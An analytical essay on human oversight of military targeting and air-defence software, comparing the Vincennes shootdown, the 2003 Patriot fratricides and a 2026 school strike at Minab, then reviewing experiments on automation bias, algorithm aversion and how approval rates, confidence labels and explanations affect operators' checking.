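When a battlefield picture contributes to a disaster, investigators can sometimes establish what data the software held, what the screen showed, and how each person interpreted it. Exercises and war reporting seldom record these details. Official inquiries published such findings on the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and on the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In both cases, software tracked and labelled objects while people supervised it under pressure, though neither case involved modern AI. A third case, the strike on a school at Minab in Iran on 28 February 2026, did involve an AI-supported system. The United States has not published an official report on the strike, so much of the account rests on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

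### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, had unusually good evidence because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data on tape. The tapes showed that the airliner was climbing the whole way and had reached about 12,000 feet when Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles. They also showed that its transponder was sending a civilian code. But an operator in the ship's control room had been calling out a falling altitude and a rising speed, which would fit a fighter diving to attack.

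The correct altitude was available, but the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched didn't show it. An operator had to read it as a number on a small display at his console, and he could tell whether the aircraft was climbing only by comparing successive readings.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. Then an operator reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty's team found no such code from the airliner on the tapes. The operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After that report, people in the control room seem to have interpreted new information to fit their expectation of an F-14, which Fogarty's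 report calls "scenario fulfillment".

About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers made his decision about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first becoming aware of a possible threat.

Several checks failed in those minutes. The crew consulted a timetable of civilian flights but didn't find the airliner, which had left late. An officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the warning, but nobody followed it up. Most of the ship's radio challenges went out on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same aircraft on his radar and judged that it was no threat, but Rogers didn't have that assessment.

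Later analysts have suggested another cause for the false reports. The Vincennes gave the airliner a track number, but the ships' linked systems then gave it a different one and reassigned the old number to a distant American warplane that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the warplane instead of the airliner. This explanation is an inference from the records, and nobody has shown that the reassignment produced the false reports.

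Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. That is a fair description of the radar, but the screens were also part of the design, and they made it hard to see that an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large displays whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The inquiry was limited because the Navy's parent department was investigating itself. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which the published report had not disclosed.

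### Patriot batteries, 2003

On the Vincennes, anyone who looked carefully at the right number would have found the mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot battery crews read their screens correctly, but the label displayed was wrong.

Patriot is an American air defence system that can classify an approaching object and, in some modes, fire at it without a further human command. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the aircraft's descent matched the system's stored profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the display showed the crew a missile heading directly towards them.

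The stored profile was broad because it covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The system queried the aircraft's identity electronically but got no reply. The British investigators thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery also lacked some of the codes it needed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters that could have corrected the label.

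The crew had about one minute. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The investigators believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

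On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Earlier, an American F-16 pilot had fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery after his cockpit instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to him. He damaged the battery's radar, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the electronic identification equipment had performed poorly, that batteries were often isolated from the wider picture, and that the system's operating rules were largely automatic. It recommended giving operators more control. The automatic rules had a sound purpose, because a ballistic missile may leave only a minute or two for a response. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with apparent success, but many friendly aircraft were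 flying in the same airspace.

Software that rarely mislabels objects can still give mostly false alerts when real threats are rare. In an invented example, one in 10,000 of the objects a battery tracks is an anti-radiation missile. The software always recognises the missile, but it also applies that label to one in 1,000 of the other objects. Among 10,000 objects, it will give one correct alert and about ten false ones, so about ten in every eleven alerts will be wrong. A crew that knew only that the software was "99.9 per cent accurate" on friendly aircraft would have little reason to suspect this.

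### Minab: what the records held

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that the school and the base shared one compound in 2013, and that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, describes commercial images from 2018 that show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. By December 2025, images showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting.

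The American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. This detail comes from unnamed officials, but it is among the best supported in the case because several news organisations reported it separately within two weeks of the strike. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the early finding was that officers at US Central Command had created the target's coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

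The age of the data is less clear, and it affects where the failure lay. CNN's sources said that the information on many targets, including the IRGC site beside the school, was more than ten years old. A picture of that age would show no fence. However, The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. By 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls and play markings were visible from space. Either the seven-year figure is approximate, or officials were looking at a picture in which a careful analyst could have recognised a school.

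Bloomberg first reported in June that an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and had written remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A source gave CNN a similar account and added that the information never reached the commanders. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who may be the same people. If they are accurate, the American military held the correct information for about seven years without it appearing in the main targeting database. Connecting the two systems might not have been enough, since somebody would still have had to read the remarks and change the site's classification.

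### The warnings and the hurry

On 7 July, CNN reported that the targeting databases carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets was years old and needed rechecking before use. A senior officer had to approve such a target before it could join the strike list, and three sources said that senior commanders had set the warnings aside. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) gives the reason as "expediency". Two of the sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment, and the White House said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

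CNN's sources said that both databases carried the warnings. The Modernized Integrated Database dates from the 1980s and relies largely on analysts to type in updates. The Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which uses AI, is meant to replace it, but the changeover is years late, and one of the sources said the older database still supplied the official target data.

Analysts were racing to update thousands of records before the bombing began. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), they started with mobile targets and the sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missiles and aircraft. They left fixed sites until later because these don't move, although their use can change.

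The order of checks was also supposed to follow the likelihood of an early strike, but the site at Minab was a low priority for checking and still became a target for the first day. The IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list, and people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site emerged among the recommended opening targets. The mismatch may have arisen because President Trump had made Iran's navy a main objective of the war, while the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea (The New York Times, 2026).

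American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each record took an hour to recheck, 125 analysts could recheck 1,000 of them in one eight-hour shift. A large intelligence agency could manage this with a few weeks' notice, although it would need many skilled people and some records would take far longer than an hour. The real workload may be much larger, because analysts had to review thousands of possible targets without knowing which ones commanders would choose.

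The Minab site also did not get a civilian-risk review, which had been routine in recent years but not compulsory. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways of striking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake. A team that looked at a current image probably would have, but a team working from the database might have seen only an IRGC base.

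### The deaths and the unpublished report

The missiles struck during morning lessons. Bloomberg's sources describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles, whereas Just Security describes three strikes on the compound. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first explosion and began calling parents, and that the second strike hit the room.

Counts of the dead differ, mostly because Iranian sources have given different totals.

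| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times in March | At least 175 | Not given |
| General prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. It lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic, for a total of 156 (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Amnesty International also uses 156, including 120 children. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited about 120 children and a total of at least 175. Human Rights Watch matched some of the names on victims' lists with details on body bags and caskets, which supports the lists but doesn't settle the total.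 The count of 156 is probably the safest figure, though it comes from an official of a government at war with the United States.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, note that Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. Experts who examined pictures of the fragments thought they were consistent with a Tomahawk. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

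The US military had not begun a full review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike by early July, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). This review, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, is the last of three stages in which analysts normally assess the damage after a strike. They had completed the first two within a week. Central Command also restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers. One official defended this, saying that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review and that the errors went back years and needed further study. Commanders went on striking Iran in the meantime, and they would have benefited from knowing how a stale record had got through.

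In April, investigators gave Central Command their findings on the Iran school strike, but the Pentagon has not published them. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the cause of the strike was still not public.

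### AI's part at Minab

In March, the New York Times reported that investigators had examined AI models and data-processing programs as possible causes. It added that Claude, the language model then used with Maven, helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

Considerable evidence supports Semafor's sources. The record was wrong long before Maven became central to targeting. According to CNN, the databases gave a correct warning and senior officers chose to go ahead. Kaine (2026), a letter from a member of the Senate's armed services committee, refers to "preselected lists of targets", which suggests that no model picked out the school on the day. No published evidence shows that an image-recognition model classified the building as a base.

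The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have prevented the strike still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before this war Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain where that expectation came from.

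Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. That may settle who was contractually responsible, but it doesn't explain why the staff believed otherwise. If users wrongly think a program is checking something, they will take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, even if every component works as specified.

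Palantir has since given Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. This shows that what the staff had been expecting was feasible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile, since it is odd that Maven's users were waiting for a warning if the databases carried clear ones. Possibly Maven displayed the targets without the databases' flags, so that senior officers saw the warnings and the staff below them did not. This is a guess, because no published account describes what Maven displayed for this target. What it displayed would be the most useful single fact in the unpublished report. If the flag was lost between the database and the display, the software's designers share the blame for a failure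 that otherwise looks like a decision by commanders.

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September argued more broadly that AI could have contributed to the school's destruction without making a mistake about the school, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In their view, the software made it easy to assemble a very long list quickly, which let leaders demand a pace that the people verifying the list couldn't match. A slower process might have reached the school later, after an analyst had updated the record.

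This is plausible, but it depends on what would have happened with less capable software. The administration might have accepted a shorter list, or it might have demanded just as many targets and got them with even less checking. The Minab site could also have been on a short list, since the IRGC's navy was a high priority.

On the public evidence, AI-supported software probably helped carry an existing error quickly to the strike list, and some people seem to have trusted it to do a check that it didn't do. The published facts can't yet establish whether the school would have been struck without the software. Many later articles state that "overreliance on AI" contributed, but most repeat Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they add little independent support.

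### Why the same repair would not work for all three

The Vincennes crew misread a correct picture, the Patriot crews accepted a wrong one, and commanders at Minab passed over the warnings on an outdated one. Better sensors would not have helped the Vincennes, whose radar was already right. A clearer display, with an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, might have helped its crew, but it would have shown the Patriot crews a nonexistent missile more clearly. The Patriot crews needed a second source of information, such as a working link to a headquarters that knew where the friendly aircraft were.

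At Minab, both the correct information and the warning existed, so the difficulty was getting anyone to act on them. The software could block a strike until somebody had recorded a new check of the building's use. Commanders would probably resist this, with some justification. If many of the Iranian records were more than ten years old, many targets carried the same warning, and nobody could have used it to identify the school. Ranking the outdated records by how many civilians might be there if each record was wrong would be more useful. A building with a new fence, a separate entrance and painted walls would then be near the top.

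Time pressure also differed. Captain Rogers and the Patriot crews believed that waiting a few more minutes could kill them, whereas the fixed building at Minab posed no such threat. American leaders had a real military reason for haste on the first day, because they wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could respond, but that reason applies much more strongly to a missile launcher than to a naval office. People had chosen the plan that set the deadline, and they could have removed one doubtful building from it.

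### How often such failures happen

These cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often systems of this kind go wrong. When a crew correctly distrusts a false alarm, usually nobody holds an inquiry. The cases also don't show how often software prevented a mistake that people would have made without it.

The same number of failures can give very different failure rates, depending on what it is divided by. Patriot units in 2003 fired on nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against their own side. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could be expected to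 kill someone. The 18 per cent rate is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to let a battery fire automatically, and the rate of one in 20,500 to a pilot deciding whether to take off.

Dividing the one school at Minab by the first day's 1,000 targets, which gives 0.1 per cent, is not a reliable way to estimate the error rate, because other errors may never have come to light. The school did because so many children died there. If another stale record led to the bombing of an empty warehouse, probably nobody outside the headquarters knows, and the military may have counted the strike as a success.

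A better estimate would come from a random sample of approved targets, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. Independent analysts would check each one against the best information available at the time. If they examined 300 and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). In a campaign as large as this one, even a 1 per cent rate would mean many mistakes, so the sample would have to be several times larger to be reassuring. To find out whether AI had raised or lowered the error rate, the analysts would also need a comparable sample of targets that people had prepared without it.

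## Experiments on people who supervise automation

An officer who reads a ranked list of reports, or approves a proposed target, is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, at first mostly with students and pilots in flight simulators and more recently with cadets and soldiers. The researchers plant the mistakes themselves so that they can count how many go unnoticed.

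People can show automation bias even when other information contradicts the machine, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. Complacency, a related problem, means watching a system less closely because it has usually worked. Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what is happening, what it means or what is likely to happen next.

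The commander at the river would make an error of commission if she sent her vehicles across because the software called the bridge safe, even though the scouts' report of cracks was on the same screen. It would be an error of omission if she never learned of the families in the school because the report about them was on the fourth page. Omissions are the greater danger because a ranked picture hides most reports by design, and she can check a wrong prompt but not a report she never sees.

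### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

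Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | None given |
| All events handled correctly (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

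Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, against 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges and map. They also followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, though the correct reading was in front of them. They still did better overall, because they handled about eleven more ordinary events correctly, which outweighed about two extra misses and four wrong actions.

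Whether that is a good exchange depends on how serious the mistakes are. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid is worth having. But if the mistakes it causes are more than about 1.8 times as serious as ordinary ones (11.2 / 6.2), the students would have been better off without it. On a battlefield, an aid might help staff handle dozens of fuel reports promptly but lead them to mishandle one report about a school.

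The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was about 94, so they didn't follow it because they believed it was nearly perfect. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that asking officers whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out how closely they check it.

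Professional pilots behaved similarly in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alert display showed a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, and then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

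Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer who tells an inquiry that she checked a target against other evidence could therefore be mistaken even if she is sincere.

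### Taking over after watching

People who have only been watching software work may struggle to take over when it fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people navigation decisions to make with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Some participants made the choices themselves with its advice, while others watched it choose. When the system failed, those who had been watching a fully automatic version took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic facts but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively solving a problem to passively following the system's solution.

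A staff officer could have the same difficulty after six hours with a ranked list. She might know that a convoy is north of the river but not why the software gave it higher priority than the bridge. If the network failed, she would have to rebuild that reasoning from hundreds of unread reports.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found a similar trade-off. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it also tended to worsen situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

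In battlefield systems, that boundary lies between ranking reports and proposing a course of action. Ranking still carries risk. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges stayed on the screen when the aid gave no alert, and students still missed two events in five. An officer using a ranked picture may have to look through several pages to find the equivalent information.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

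*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice on a task closer to military work, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm after answering and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

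People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. If the comparison holds, a short introduction to AI could make some officers rely on it more than they should.

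These percentages aren't error rates, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the downward part of the curve depends on few people at the extreme. Participants were also poor at the task. They identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

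In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Skill at the task therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. The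 study can't show that military training explains the rest, because West Point also selects its students, and the public took the survey three years earlier, mostly before they could have used ChatGPT.

The study also reports that people often failed to follow correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. They report 516, which is nearly all of them. The 44.4 per cent therefore probably includes many trials in which cadets were right from the start.

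Even on the estimate that counts only wrong advice, the cadets followed it far less often than Skitka's students, who obeyed 65 per cent of wrong instructions. This may be partly because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Skitka's students got the instruction first, while they were busy with a joystick. A ranked picture is more like Skitka's experiment, because an officer sees the software's ranking before forming her own. The aircraft experiments also could not measure omissions, because every round showed participants an aircraft and asked about it.

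### When people trust the software too little

Some of the best-matched military evidence suggests that people can also trust automation too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. The aversion was strongest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

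This aversion is good news if it means that soldiers slow down when many civilians may die, but whether it does good or harm depends on what the software recommends. A soldier who rejects a recommendation to strike may prevent a disaster, while rejecting a correct warning that a building is full of people may cause one. The result also concerns only recommendations that people saw, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed a building missing from a list.

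In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones change people's answers. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. But the survey measured what officers said about trust, which may differ from how they would act. The pilots with the false fire alert had also described a sensible rule that they hadn't followed.

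Civilian professionals can also rely too little on useful automation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions about their patients' images. On average, the radiologists' performance didn't improve, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although the two overlapped. This resembles the double counting that can inflate a report about a bridge. A commander might likewise feel reassured when the software agrees with her, without realising that both relied on the same scout.

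An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers attributed the underweighting more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI. An officer can therefore trust an AI system too little in one case and ignore good advice, then trust it too much in the next and skip a necessary check.

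Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's system had the right data and the crew followed their own judgement. That is debatable, because the crew seem to have misread or misheard the data rather than weighed a correct output and rejected it.

### How well the participants stand in for soldiers

Students take part in these experiments for course credit. They have minutes of practice, and no one is harmed if they miss a gauge. A trained intelligence officer knows far more about her task and has much stronger reasons to be careful, so she might catch faults that a student would miss. But she may have been awake for twenty hours, with artillery landing nearby and a superior asking why the strike list is late. It is hard to tell whether her training and motivation would outweigh the effects of fatigue and pressure.

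The evidence transfers best where it depends on ordinary limits of attention. A person can't watch a joystick task and four gauges equally well, and military training doesn't remove that limit. The pilots' response to the false fire alert supports this, since they were experienced and had been reminded of the other indicators. The sizes of the effects transfer much less well. Skitka's students missed 41 per cent of what their automated aid failed to flag, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of what staff using Maven would miss.

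Those students also saw twelve faults in 100 events. A mature system might make a serious mistake once in a thousand events, so its users would have fewer reminders to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system may therefore leave people less able to catch the mistakes it still makes.

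The expert-system navigation experiment and the aircraft identification survey are even further from the real setting. Participants were given one clear question at a time, so they didn't have to notice that a question existed, as headquarters staff do. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest to the real setting because it used military personnel and a copy of a real interface, but even a good replica can't reproduce the consequences of killing someone.

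### Thirty-six seconds each

Suppose the software sends one officer 100 recommendations an hour. She has an average of 36 seconds to review each one if she does nothing else, or 27 seconds if other duties take a quarter of the hour.

As an illustration, a system might make 100 recommendations an hour, and a proper check of each might take three minutes, long enough to open the source image, read its date and look for a conflicting report. Checking all of them would take five officers. One officer working alone could glance at each one for 12 seconds, which takes 20 minutes, and use the other 40 minutes to check 13 of them properly.

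If three of the 100 are wrong in ways that she wouldn't notice at a glance, and she picks her 13 at random, she has about a 66 per cent chance of checking none of them. She would do better to pick those that could do the most harm if they were wrong. But she still wouldn't have time on this timetable to look for reports that the software didn't show her.

In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) and reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every item, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses. The workshops explored how people approach the work and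 what they want from an interface, so these preferences don't prove that selective checking catches more errors.

Limiting how many recommendations each officer receives per hour would protect the time they have to check them, but in a crisis some recommendations would have to wait.

### What an approval rate can hide

A headquarters might report that its officers approve 99 per cent of the software's recommendations. That figure alone doesn't show that the software is accurate or that the officers approve everything. The two systems below would both produce it, assuming that officers never reject a correct recommendation.

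| Out of 1,000 recommendations | System wrong 1% of the time | System wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong and rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong but approved | 0 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |

In the first case, the officers catch every error. In the second, they let two out of three through. Under the same assumption, the general relation is:

rejection rate = error rate × share of errors caught

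A rejection rate of 1 per cent would also fit a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and officers who catch one error in ten. The rejection rate is the product of the system's error rate and the share of errors that officers catch, so an evaluator needs to know one of these to work out the other.

Real officers also reject some correct recommendations, so an evaluator can learn even less from the approval rate. If an officer rejected ten of 1,000 items at random from the system that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, her approval rate would still be 99 per cent, but she would catch, on average, only 0.3 of the 30 errors. A change in the rate over time is just as ambiguous, because approvals might rise when the software improves or when officers on the night shift get tired.

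Rechecking a random sample of approved items would distinguish the two systems in the table. About 2 per cent of the second system's approvals are wrong, so a sample of 150 would have roughly a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. At ten minutes per item, the recheck would take 25 hours of staff time, which a headquarters could spread over several weeks. Reviewers would also have to sample the reports the software left out, because neither the approval rate nor the sample of approved items would show whether any of those were important.

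*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when a system fails, detect its individual errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An approval rate measures none of these. The paper also distinguishes supervising a system in real time from looking for patterns over days or weeks. People who do the latter may be more likely to notice that reports about schools keep ending up on the fourth page, because no single hour contains enough of these reports to reveal the pattern.

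### Confidence labels and explanations

A display can show how confident the software is, or how much testing it has had, to help people decide where to concentrate. The West Point cadets responded to information about testing, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when its testing was still going on. The matched members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

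The cadets' response would be sensible if the label were true. In the experiment, however, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the label was unrelated to its accuracy. A false label would therefore have misled the cadets more than the public. Richard and colleagues add that an operator can only learn how far to rely on a system if its performance has a defined baseline. An AI agent that changes its sources and memory from week to week may not have one.

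Labels for individual recommendations could save time. The best policy in the fact-checking experiment let the AI settle the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. If the AI were confident about 70 of an officer's 100 recommendations, she would have two minutes for each of the other 30. This could work for routine fuel reports. For targets, it would conflict with the promise that people make every decision. It would also leave confident mistakes unchecked, and a database that lists a school as a naval base could easily cause one.

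Explanations made the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* less averse to the system's advice. This helps when the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation could also make a soldier more likely to accept wrong advice, so an evaluation should count good and bad decisions as well as acceptance. According to a review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people engage with the output and verify it independently.

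Explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, an 80-word explanation takes 20 seconds, more than half of a 36-second budget. A link to the original photograph, with its date in large figures, might be more useful than a paragraph about how the model reached its answer.

### Training, delay and a second person

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instruction that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others were told they must. A third group also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

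Students given the training about bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with the usual training. Ordering students to check made no significant difference, and neither did the word on the screen. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

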